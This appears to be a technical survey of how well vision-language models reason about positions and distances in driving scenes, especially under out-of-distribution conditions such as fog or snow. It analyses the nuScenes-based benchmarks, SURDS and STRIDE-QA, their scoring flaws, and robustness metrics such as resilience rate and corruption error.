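# Out-of-distribution robustness of vision-language spatial reasoning in driving scenes

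## What is spatial reasoning in driving, and when is a scene out of distribution?

Spatial reasoning in driving means using a vehicle's sensors to work out the positions, distances, directions and sizes of surrounding objects, and the relations between them. Researchers now test this ability in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. They give the model a picture of a road scene and ask, for instance, whether a cyclist is to the left of a van. Most such tests draw on a few datasets of ordinary city driving. A scene is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the data used to train the model or build the test, as a blizzard or a crash site would. OOD robustness is the extent to which the model's answers stay correct in such scenes.

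Suppose the ego vehicle, the car that carries the cameras and serves as the reference point for every position, is waiting at a junction. A van stands 12 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. A cyclist is 15 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and a pedestrian with a stroller is 16 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left. There is also a traffic cone 6 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right. One can ask:

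- **A relation question.** Is the cyclist to the left of the van? Yes.
- **A distance question.** How far is the cyclist from the van? They are 4 metres apart sideways and 3 metres apart lengthways, so 5 metres.
- **A multi-step question.** Of the things to the left of the van, which is nearest to the ego vehicle? The cyclist, at about 15 metres against the pedestrian's 17. A model that skips the first step and picks the nearest thing overall will answer with the cone.

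Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *NUSCENES-SPATIALQA*, generated about 3.5 million questions of roughly these types.

### From camera image to answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a tutorial book, boils the work of nearly every VLM down to encoding, reasoning and decoding. In more detail:

1. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels. A driving image of 1600 by 900 pixels yields about 5,600 of them. The encoder turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and then mixes information between the vectors, so that each one also reflects its surroundings.
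2. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, an openly released model family from Alibaba, this network also merges each block of four vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). That would leave about 1,400 for the image above.
3. The language model receives the image vectors and the question as a single sequence. It processes the image vectors just as it would process words.
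4. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the image, the question and whatever it has already written. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

The model produces "five metres" the same way it produces "yes", as a likely continuation, without measuring anything. Whether the answer reflects the geometry of the scene depends on what training put into the vectors and the language model. The language model can also produce a fluent answer without an image, so *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) pairs each test with a blind run, which uses the same model and text without the pictures, and reports the difference.

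### Why metres are harder than left and right

An image shows left and right almost directly, since the cyclist's pixels lie to the left of the van's, but it doesn't show distance directly because a camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor. In the simplest camera model, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* covers *h* = *fH*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The distance is therefore *Z* = *fH*/*h*, but the image gives only *h*. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a figure 60 pixels tall could be a 1.75-metre adult 35 metres away or a 1.2-metre child 24 metres away.

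In *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call estimating depth from a single image ill-posed because scenes of different scale can produce identical images. They distinguish metric depth, which is in real units, from relative depth, which gives only the order and proportions of the distances. Much of spatial reasoning needs only relative depth. If a model takes the whole junction to be 1.4 times its true size, it can still tell that the cyclist is to the left of the van and is the nearest thing on that side, but it will put the cyclist 7 metres away instead of 5. Tolerance-based accuracy, a common scoring rule, would count that distance as wrong because it accepts only answers from 75% to 125% of the true value.

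Models get around the ambiguity with learned cues, above all the usual sizes of familiar things. *Metric-Bench* (2026) notes that people also judge scale from reference objects. There is decent evidence that such objects help models too. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models that estimate metric depth for every pixel. In pairs of photographs that differed only in whether a table was empty or had objects on it, adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. Fresh snow that buries road markings and kerbs may similarly deprive models of scale cues, though the study did not test that. Position in the frame is another cue. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by van Dijk and de Croon, who altered input images and found that one depth network relied mainly on how high an object sat in the picture rather than its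 apparent size. This cue works on flat roads with a camera at a fixed height, and presumably less well elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues tested how often depth models fail, counting an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels came out within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best of their 18 model evaluations failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven datasets of everyday scenes. Of all failures, 78.8% had the structure of the scene right and only the scale wrong. Ordinary driving can be much easier. One model, given the camera's true focal length, failed on 0.3% of images from KITTI, an older German driving dataset. These are specialised depth models, and a general VLM answering in words may do much worse. But the KITTI result suggests that the regularities of normal driving do much to resolve the ambiguity about depth, so it is important to know what happens when those regularities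 are missing. *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration* (2026) warns that scale estimates based on language alone, for example on the typical size of a named object, are unreliable in unfamiliar settings.

### nuScenes, the usual source

The normal driving in most of these tests comes from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with two small electric cars. Each car carried six cameras that together covered all directions, five radars, and one lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distances of up to 70 metres to within about 2 centimetres. For two frames per second, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around every object in 23 categories, provided at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. Because the boxes have positions and sizes in metres, a program can compute the answers to spatial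 questions from them without anyone looking at the pictures.

The scenes are not bland. The team picked them by hand from about 15 hours of driving and favoured busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers, ambulances and animals. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the labelled frames and night for 11.6%. Still, the gaps are large:

- **Weather.** The drives covered sun, cloud and rain, with no mention of snow or fog. Even "rain" is a loose label, which the team applied to any scene with drops on the windshield, whether or not rain was falling.
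- **Roads and events.** The cars averaged 16 km/h in urban and suburban streets, so there is no highway driving. The selection criteria include dangerous situations but not collisions. Looking back in *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), Fong, Liong and colleagues call for future datasets to concentrate more on rare cases, which they hold responsible for most accidents involving autonomous vehicles.
- **Objects.** The most common category has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common. Wheelchairs, strollers, debris, animals and ambulances all have a category, but the official object-detection task leaves them out and keeps only 10 classes. Anything outside the 23 categories has no box at all.

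Models can also perform poorly in conditions that the dataset includes. Caesar and colleagues compared three object detectors on subsets of the data. At night, the two camera-based detectors scored 55% and 58% below their overall results, and the lidar-based one scored 36% below. In rain, the results ranged from a 10% drop to a 3% gain, which the team attributes partly to the loose rain label. These were 2019 detectors, not VLMs. Night scenes are also harder to label and contain few objects, so darkness alone does not explain the size of the drop.

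The standard test portion of nuScenes was not designed to reveal such weaknesses. Fong and colleagues explain that they split the data to balance night, rain and city across training and test. Both parts come from the same streets, and they quote a finding that over 80% of validation and test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. This was reasonable for a robotaxi that stays in a mapped area, but a high score on the test portion is very little evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. The organisation behind nuScenes did look for snow when it assembled a sister dataset, nuImages, but those images have only two-dimensional labels and no lidar, so they cannot supply true distances as nuScenes can.

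### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between two datasets in their mix of images, questions and answers. An image depends on the layout of the scene, the weather and light, and the camera, while the correct answer to a spatial question depends only on the layout and the question. Shifts can be classified by which of these factors changes.

| What changes | Example at the junction | Does the correct spatial answer stay the same? |
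| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance: weather, light, camera faults | Fog comes in, or dirt covers part of a lens | Yes, as long as nothing moves |
| Events | The van lies on its side across the lane | Not in general: a new layout needs a new answer, by the same geometry |
| Vocabulary of objects and relations | A question about a mobility scooter, or about what is "wedged between" two cars | Yes for the old questions; the new ones need answers that the labels may not contain |
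| Place or camera | The same layout in another country, or through a wider lens | Yes for positions in metres; not always for questions that depend on traffic rules or on the picture frame |

Changed appearance is the easiest to study because the correct answers stay the same. A researcher can take a clear image, add fog, blur or missing pixels, and ask the same question again. An artificial change like this, which leaves the layout untouched, is called a corruption, and DriveBench is a well-known benchmark of this type. A natural shift is a difference recorded in the real world. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use real recordings of fog, rain and snow in *ObsDriveBench*. They point out that real weather affects each sensor differently: cameras lose visibility, lidar returns become sparse and unstable, and radar is less affected but gives only coarse positions.

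The robustness gap is the score under standard conditions minus the score under changed conditions. With a corruption, both scores come from identical scenes, so the image change must cause the gap, but a snow filter over a sunny street leaves out other effects of real snow. In real snow, people also drive differently, lane markings disappear, and the recording probably comes from another town, so it is harder to tell which change caused the gap. With either approach, the image may no longer show what the answer key records. In thick enough fog, a cyclist is still 5 metres from the van, but no one could tell from the picture. The best response is then to say that the cyclist is not visible, but a test that accepts only "5 metres" will reward a lucky guess instead.

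When the events in a scene change, the old answers no longer apply and the researcher needs new measurements. These can be hard to get, since dashcam footage of a crash rarely comes with lidar. When the vocabulary changes, an existing image may still be usable, but the labels may be missing. A scooter may be in plain view in a nuScenes image, but without a box it has no recorded position from which to compute an answer, so a person has to supply the answer. New relations raise the same problem, because "in front of" is much easier to determine from boxes than "wedged between".

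Changes of place or camera can badly affect distance estimates. Fong and colleagues give the focal length of the front and side cameras on the nuScenes cars as 5.5 millimetres and that of the rear camera as 4 millimetres. By the formula above, a model that treated the rear picture as if it came from the front camera would put a car 20 metres behind at 27.5 metres, which is outside the accepted band. Some depth models avoid this error by converting every image to one standard focal length, an approach that *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) traces to Metric3D. Place also affects which lane is oncoming, since oncoming traffic on a two-way street passes on the left in Boston and on the right in Singapore. The answer to "Is the cyclist in the oncoming lane?" may therefore differ between the two cities, even though the answer to "Is the cyclist to the left of the van?" stays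 the same. Robotics researchers run competitions on such shifts, and *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports separate tracks for moved sensors and for transfer between cars, drones and four-legged robots, alongside a track for VLMs in driving.

### Out of distribution relative to what?

The definition works well for a detector trained only on nuScenes, to which snow is new. It is harder to apply to VLMs because they learn from enormous collections of web images, including many of snow and wheelchairs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes image-text pairs from the web, a knowledge collection that includes vehicles among its categories, and examples added where the data looked sparse, but it describes only the types of data, not individual images. A snowy street that is unusual by nuScenes standards may be ordinary for such a model.

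The tests are still useful. A web photograph captioned "cars in the snow" teaches a model what snow looks like, but not that the second car is 14 metres away. The model may therefore have seen plenty of snow without having seen snowy images paired with metric questions and correct answers, which is the combination that matters for spatial reasoning.

Whether a scene is out of distribution also depends on how the model was trained. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, targeted dataset, changes what counts as unfamiliar. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on normal weather and then trained it further on fog, snow, sleet and rain by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After the second stage, a good score in fog shows that training on fog helps, not that the model is robust to something new. In zero-shot testing, the model has had no training on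 the benchmark's own data, so the same test can be zero-shot for one model and not for another. Jiang and colleagues found that 5 of their 11 depth models had trained on DDAD, one of the seven datasets in their comparison. Zero-shot also does not imply out of distribution, since a model that has never trained on nuScenes may well have trained on many other street photographs.

The makers of closed models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot verify either point. nuScenes has been public since 2019, so its images could be in the training data too. We can still say with confidence that a scene is out of distribution relative to a named dataset or benchmark. Snow, for example, is out of distribution for nuScenes, though it may not be for the model.

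## How are spatial questions made from standard driving datasets, and how well do models answer them?

A program can generate millions of spatial questions and correct answers from the labelled boxes in nuScenes. Two of the main benchmarks, NuScenes-SpatialQA and SURDS, are made this way. A third, STRIDE-QA, uses the same method on recordings from Tokyo and adds questions about what will happen in the next few seconds. Models not trained on these benchmarks mostly score badly, sometimes no better than a coin flip, while small models trained on them score far higher. Both results need to be interpreted with some care, because the scores depend to a surprising degree on how the questions are worded and graded.

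### From a labelled box to a question

Tian and colleagues built NuScenes-SpatialQA in April 2025 from the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, with 40 labelled frames per scene and six camera pictures per frame. Their program works in five steps:

1. **Projection.** nuScenes has three-dimensional boxes but no hand-drawn outlines in the pictures. The program uses each camera's calibration to work out which pixels a box covers.
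2. **Filtering.** It drops every object that nuScenes does not rate as fully visible, and every object that is 40 pixels or less in width or height.
3. **Captioning.** A question has to name its objects, and "the car" is no use in a street full of cars. For each object, the program finds up to three frames in which the object appears largest and keeps the brightest. It cuts the object out with a margin of 100 pixels, and Llama-3.2-11B, a VLM from Meta, describes it in a short phrase such as "the man in tan t-shirt and jeans".
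4. **Scene graph.** For each picture, the program lists the objects, with their positions, sizes and captions. It also lists the pairs of objects, with the distance between them, their offsets along and across the ego vehicle's heading, and the bearing from one to the other.
5. **Templates.** The program inserts the captions into 38 fixed sentence patterns and reads the answers off the graph.

Fourteen of the patterns produce about 2.5 million yes-or-no questions about relations and relative size, such as "Is X behind Y?" Ten produce about 0.6 million questions that ask for a number. The rest produce about 0.2 million "reasoning" questions, which are either direct or situational. A direct question might ask which of four objects is closest to a fifth. A situational question adds a premise, such as that the gap between two objects is closing at 2 metres per second, and might ask whether they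 will collide within 5 seconds.

Suppose a car is 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 3 metres to the left, and a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right. They are 20 − 12 = 8 metres apart along the road and 3 + 1 = 4 metres apart across it, so the distance between them is √(8² + 4²) = √80, or about 8.9 metres. The benchmark accepts any answer from 6.7 to 11.2 metres. The program measures between the centres of the boxes, but a person would probably judge the gap from the nearest corner of the car. If the car is 4.6 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and parallel to the road, that gap is about 6.5 metres, which counts as wrong.

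### What the construction leaves out

The filters make sense for a fair test, since nobody can answer a question about an invisible object, but they also remove many of the hard cases in driving, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van. The size limit also excludes pedestrians at fairly short distances. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a pedestrian 0.7 metres wide covers 42 pixels at 20 metres, so the one in the example only just qualifies. A pedestrian at 25 metres would be excluded, while cars still qualify beyond 50 metres.

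Captions come preferentially from bright crops, but the program reuses them in every frame where the object appears, including dark ones. A man whose T-shirt looked tan under a street lamp is still "the man in tan t-shirt" in frames where nobody could tell its colour. Tian and colleagues also describe no check that two objects in a picture have different captions, so some questions may have two possible subjects. *Retrieve-to-Localize* (2026), a paper on locating objects in lidar data, also notes that the benchmark takes its object references from camera-image captions.

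The relation templates cover left and right, front and behind, above and below, and a few size comparisons, but not "between", "alongside" or "blocking". The closest are two situational templates, which ask whether an object will hide another as the ego vehicle moves forward and whether a vehicle of a given width could pass between two objects. NuScenes-QA, an earlier question set also based on nuScenes, is narrower still, with relations limited to six broad angular sectors, according to *Retrieve-to-Localize*. Tian and colleagues list their benchmark's restriction to urban driving as a limitation.

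### Scoring a number

For numerical questions, Tian and colleagues report tolerance-based accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is within 75% to 125% of the true value, and mean absolute error (MAE). MAE is the average size of the error in metres or degrees, whether the answers are too high or too low. For *N* questions with true values *y* and answers *ŷ*, MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*ŷ* − *y*|. In the example, answers of 6.5 and 40 metres both count as wrong under tolerance-based accuracy, but they add 2.4 and 31.1 metres to the total error used to calculate MAE.

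A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 80.8% of object lengths within the band, yet its MAE for length was 9.1 metres. Correct answers can contribute only about a metre to that figure, so the wrong ones must have been off by about 40 metres on average. Wrong units might explain these errors, for example if the model gave a car's length as 450 because it was using centimetres, but Tian and colleagues do not look into this.

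A model can also score on tolerance-based accuracy by giving the same well-chosen answer every time. "15 metres" is accepted for every true distance from 12 to 20 metres, so if a fifth of the distances in a test fall in that range, a model that always answers "15 metres" will score 20%. All six models in the main comparison scored below 14% on distance.

### Scores near chance on position

| Model | Left/right | Front/behind | All relation questions | Distance | All numerical questions |
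| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7B | 49.8% | 50.1% | 53.3% | 13.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 51.5% | 50.8% | 54.3% | 6.7% | 16.1% |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 50.1% | 49.9% | 51.0% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.6% | 50.1% | 58.0% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny (3B) | 53.2% | 50.1% | 52.1% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| SpatialRGPT (8B) | 50.9% | 50.4% | 59.8% | 7.5% | 14.6% |

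Random guessing scores 50% on the relation questions. All six models scored between 49.9% and 50.8% on front and behind, and hardly better on left and right, even though an image shows left and right almost directly. This suggests that the models often failed to find the right objects or did not look for them.

The averages overstate the models' spatial ability because size questions raise them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 58.0% includes 68.6% on which of two objects is larger, and SpatialRGPT, which was trained specifically for spatial questions, reached 72.3% there. A model can often answer these questions from the captions alone, since a bus is larger than a man in jeans in any picture. Length questions similarly raise the numerical average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.8% on the length of objects, which are mostly car-sized, but only 13% to 14% on distance and on each of the two offsets. It scored below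 0.1% on height, with an average error of 45 metres. A problem with units or answer format seems much more likely than a failure of vision, because "1.7 metres" would be acceptable for most adults and most cars.

Larger models did better on relation questions but worse on numerical ones. Among LLaVA-v1.6 models that share a design, relation scores rose from 49.8% at 7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion and 60.8% at 34 billion, while numerical scores fell from 33.9% to 26.9% to 20.4%.

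Scores on the situational questions look much better, at up to 84%. Tian and colleagues suggest that models can draw on general knowledge here, but some models may have given the same answer to every question. All the situational templates have yes-or-no answers, and the scores of DeepSeek-VL2-tiny (84.41%) and LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna-7B (15.59%) add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered "no" and the other always answered "yes". If that is what happened, the more common answer is correct 84.41% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 84.06%, did no better than it would have by always giving that answer.

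This also bears on a result that other papers have picked up, that step-by-step reasoning hurts. Tian and colleagues asked five of the models to reason before answering the direct and situational questions, and four got worse:

- LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7B fell by 13.7 points.
- DeepSeek-VL2-tiny fell by 13.3 points.
- Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 7.4 points, to 63.7%.
- SpatialRGPT fell by 6.3 points.
- BLIP-2 gained 0.5 points.

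The effect also appears outside driving. *Spatial-SSRL* (2025), a paper on training models for spatial tasks, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 87.0% to 70.6% on What'sUp, a test of simple spatial relations, when it reasoned first. But half of each model's average in the driving test comes from the situational questions. A model that had been scoring 84% with a fixed answer will lose points once it varies its answers, even if it understands the scene no worse. The models are also small and date from before long reasoning became a standard part of training. I would not assume the result holds for current models without a new test.

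### SURDS and the meaning of "in front"

In *SURDS*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) filter the same source much more strictly. Their benchmark first appeared as DriveMLLM, and the May 2025 version has 41,080 training questions and 9,250 validation questions. They discard an object if another labelled object's box overlaps it by more than 80% of the smaller box, or if too few lidar points of the right class fall within its outline, which suggests that something unlabelled, such as a fence, is in the way. They also discard any picture with several objects of the same class, so that "the pedestrian" can only mean one person. A VLM then describes each remaining object, and they drop those with unclear descriptions.

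The filters keep 5,919 of about 36,000 validation images, or roughly one in six. The rule against repeated classes removes most busy streets. The last filter probably removes a larger share of night and rain images, since blur and darkness make descriptions unclear. The remaining images are therefore cleaner than nuScenes as a whole, where conditions were already mild.

There are six tasks, three about a single object and three about a pair:

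- **Heading.** The model picks one of four compass directions for the object, given the direction in which the camera points.
- **Pixel location.** The model gives image coordinates and earns more credit the closer they are to the centre of the object.
- **Depth.** The model chooses among three ranges, such as 15 to 18, 19 to 23 or 24 to 31 metres.
- **Pairs.** The model says which object is closer to the camera, which is further left or right, and whether one is in front of or behind the other. "Almost the same" is always a third option.

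| Model, May 2025 | Depth | Which is closer | Left/right | Front/behind | All six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers | 34.3% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 11.6% | 47.9% | 3.1% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.0% | 69.3% | 77.3% | 20.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.0% | 58.1% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
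| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on SURDS | 69.8% | 49.3% | 51.4% | 8.5% | 40.8% |

The random-choice scores in the top row are oddly low for some tasks. Random choice among three options should be right a third of the time, as it is for depth, but it scores near one in nine on the pair tasks. On the heading task, which has four options, it scores 5.7%, near one in sixteen. Those are the odds of guessing right twice in a row. My best guess is that the scoring code gives credit only when a model also answers a second version of the question correctly, although Guo and colleagues describe the rule as one point per matching answer. Either way, this random row is a better baseline for SURDS scores than a third.

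The front/behind results are even odder. SURDS counts the object *farther* from the camera as the one in front, and the prompt says so, so a model that can tell which of two objects is closer has almost everything it needs to answer. Yet Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 69.3% on which object is closer and 20.0% on front and behind, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B shows the same pattern. I think these models can see the order of the objects well enough but misapply SURDS's convention, because in ordinary English the nearer car is often the one "in front".

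The same confusion may explain some of the 50% scores on NuScenes-SpatialQA, where the templates do not define "in front". The dataset also includes rear-camera views. If the answer key follows the ego vehicle's heading, as the scene graph suggests, then the object nearer to the camera is the one "in front" in those views. A model that reads the phrase consistently could then be right in the forward views and wrong in the rear ones. A front/behind score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot tell near from far. This ambiguity does not account for all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, since that model was close to random on SURDS even for left and right.

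Answer format also affects scores. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, scored 2.5% on depth, far below random choice, so most of its answers cannot have been ordinary attempts to pick an option. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (Chen, Jia and Zhong, 2026) reports that the same model scores 91.7% on left and right and 67.6% on front and behind on DriveMLLM, which uses eight tasks and different scoring. On SURDS, it scored 47.9% and 3.1% on the same two tasks. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised its score on one DriveMLLM distance task from 14.7% to 71.2% and lowered its score on another from 46.1% to zero. None of these figures directly measures how well GPT-4o understands space.

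### STRIDE-QA and questions over time

Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE-QA*, recorded over 100 hours of driving in Tokyo and annotated the recordings with software rather than by hand. A detector that combines lidar and cameras finds objects in 45 categories, a tracker follows them from frame to frame, and templates turn the results into about 16 million questions. The team marks each object with a numbered region in the image, which avoids the ambiguity of describing objects in words.

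To check the labels, they ran the software on 100 separate scenes that people had annotated by hand. The detected positions were off by 14 centimetres on average, which is easily accurate enough for a 25% tolerance. But the tracker's recall was only 0.70, so it missed about three objects in ten. The benchmark has no questions about these missed objects, which are presumably the distant, hidden or unusual ones. Further filters remove objects with doubtful outlines. The benchmark's coverage is therefore limited by the detector as well as by the question templates.

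The test set has 409 short sequences from recording dates that the team kept out of training. The team left out static and repetitive scenes. A model receives four frames from the front camera, half a second apart, with one object marked. It must estimate the object's distance, heading angle and speed now and after 1, 2 and 3 seconds, along with the ego vehicle's speed. The marked object is an ordinary car in 303 sequences, a pedestrian in 17 and a bicycle in 13, so the results are mostly about cars.

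The main score, localisation success, requires both a distance within 25% of the truth and a heading within 10 degrees. The car from the earlier example is 12.4 metres away, 14 degrees to the left, so a model would have to answer between 9.3 and 15.5 metres and between 4 and 24 degrees to the left. An answer of "12 metres, straight ahead" would fail because its heading is off by 14 degrees.

| Model, August 2025 | Now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Right at all four times |
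| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on STRIDE-QA | 96.3% | 46.2% | 38.4% | 38.9% | 28.4% |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's heading accuracy from 1.0% to 96.3%, but some of that gain probably came from learning how to express an angle, not from spatial skill. The camera's field of view is 60 degrees, so a visible object is never more than 30 degrees off centre. If headings were evenly spread, a model that always answered "0 degrees" would be right a third of the time. The untrained model scored far below that, and Ishihara and colleagues observe that it repeats similar wrong guesses whatever the picture shows.

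When distance is scored alone, the share of acceptable answers for the present moment rose from 21.8% to 96.3%. Giving the same distance every time is unlikely to produce that gain, given the spread of distances in the test. So a 7-billion-parameter VLM can learn to estimate distance in metres from one camera, at least in one city and with a camera it has trained on. Learned cues, such as the familiar sizes of objects and their height in the frame, work best under these conditions.

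Predictions are much less accurate. In 266 of the 409 sequences the object leaves the front camera's view within 3 seconds, and accuracy drops most sharply in scenes where this is common, such as overtaking. Ishihara and colleagues conclude that models need the side and rear cameras too. They say they could not measure how well the skill carries over to other datasets. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has since used 1,000 samples from the benchmark in a study that includes corrupted images.

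### How far scores have risen since 2025

Progress is clearest on SURDS, among models trained on it. The best overall score rose from 40.8% in May 2025 to 84.3% in March 2026. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the higher score in *LaST-VLA* by fine-tuning a model whose internal states they had aligned with those of a 3D reconstruction model and a video model. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough for most of the gain. With it, InternVL3-8B, a general open model, reached 76.6%, and the 2-billion-parameter version reached 71.2%. Front/behind accuracy was only 8.5% for the best model of 2025 but 84.4% for the fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, so models can evidently learn the convention.

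The depth task, one of the six, looks broken, though. InternVL3-8B and both sizes of LaST-VLA scored 100% on it, and InternVL3-2B scored 99.9%. Yet InternVL3-8B scored only 82.1% on which of two objects is closer, which should be easier. Something in the depth task's answer options probably gives away the correct range, and the models learn to use it during fine-tuning. Running them without the image would test this. Without the depth task, the best average still rises from 35.0% to 81.2%, so the overall improvement doesn't depend on the depth score.

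Scores for models that have not trained on SURDS show no sign of rising. Among these models, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 35.7%, from May 2025, is still the highest, and *OmniDrive-R1* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) reported 32.0% that December. This probably reflects which models have been tested more than what models can do. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on SURDS, NuScenes-SpatialQA or STRIDE-QA, and I expect they would do considerably better than GPT-4o.

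Chen and colleagues (September 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a set of tools, including one that returns an object's position in metres from a separate 3D perception system. Without training on DriveMLLM, the model averaged 74.4% on it, compared with 57.0% for AgentThink, an earlier model with tools, and 43.2% for GPT-4o. On the Tokyo sequences of STRIDE-QA, it averaged 3.9% over the four time points, below GPT-4o's 9.6%. Chen and colleagues' table also lists Qwen3-VL-8B on STRIDE-QA, but that row differs by only one digit from the row Ishihara and colleagues published for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it may not be a measurement of the newer model.

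These starting scores limit what any robustness test can measure. A model that scores 50% on front and behind in clear weather will also score about 50% in fog, but the near-zero gap doesn't show that it is robust. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 58.0% on the relation questions of NuScenes-SpatialQA, so it can lose only 8 points before it does no better than guessing. LaST-VLA-8B scores 90.3% on left and right in SURDS, where random answers get 11.6%, so its score has plenty of room to fall in fog or snow. But it reached that score by training on 41,080 questions about clear, uncrowded pictures from Boston and Singapore, so a drop elsewhere could come from the unfamiliar streets as easily as from the weather.

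## How can a test tell robustness from guessing?

Fog cannot lower the score of a model that is only guessing, so a test must first measure how much of the score depends on the image, and then how much of it remains when conditions change. The test must also separate answers that should stay the same from those that should change. For example, a cyclist to the left of a van is still to its left in fog, but the driver may now need to turn on the headlights. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) built a driving test around these distinctions in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*. Their results are informative but don't fully support the paper's conclusions.

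### Measuring a fall in the score

Two hypothetical models answer two-choice questions. The weak one gets 58% right in clear weather and 54% in fog, and the strong one gets 90% and 80%. Without the image, the weak model scores 53% and the strong one 55%. An older reference model scores 53% in clear weather and 52% in fog.

| Measure | Calculation | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
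| Robustness gap | clean score − fog score | 4 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | fog score ÷ clean score | 93% | 89% |
| Corruption error | errors in fog ÷ reference model's errors in fog | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) | 16%, then 8% | 80%, then 60% |
| Share of the image's benefit lost | gap ÷ (clean score − no-image score) | 80% | 29% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The weak model started only 8 points above that and lost half of those points, while the strong model started 40 points above it and lost a quarter. The gap and the ratio make the weak model look more robust because neither accounts for the score from guessing.

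Driving researchers took the ratio from work on object detectors, where it makes more sense. *Robo3D* (2023), a robustness test for lidar models, calls it the resilience rate. For each type of corruption, it averages the accuracy over three levels of severity and divides by the clean accuracy:

RR = (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + Acc₃) / (3 × Acc_clean)

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the resilience rate averaged over all types of corruption. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies the same formula to corrupted nuScenes images, with the dataset's own detection score in place of accuracy, and *MSC-Bench* (2025) uses it under the name "resilience score". Drawing boxes at random gives a detection score close to zero, so most of a trained detector's clean score reflects real skill. But a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random gets a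 resilience rate of 100%.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) uses an older measure, corruption error. This is the sum of a classifier's error rates over five severities of one type of corruption, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The average over 15 types of corruption is the mean corruption error (mCE), and a value below 1 means fewer errors than AlexNet. *Robo3D* uses the same formula with three severities and a different reference model.

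This measure rewards general accuracy as much as steadiness, so the same 2018 paper adds a relative version that first subtracts each model's clean error. In the example, the weak model's error rises by 4 points and the reference model's by 1, giving a relative corruption error of 4. The weak model looks slightly better than the reference on the original measure but four times as fragile on the relative one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet classifiers in the paper's later version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

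All these averages treat "mild" and "severe" as comparable across corruptions, which is doubtful. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench* that mild glass blur lowered the scores of nine open VLMs on a general picture test by 8.1 points, while a severe loss of brightness lowered them by 1.6.

Chance correction puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, define it as

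CAA = (Acc − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the expected score from random choice. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means all correct. On MMSI, a spatial test with four options, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 41.8% in 2025, which is only 22% after the correction. Since the formula divides by 1 − *r*, it doubles every difference on two-choice questions.

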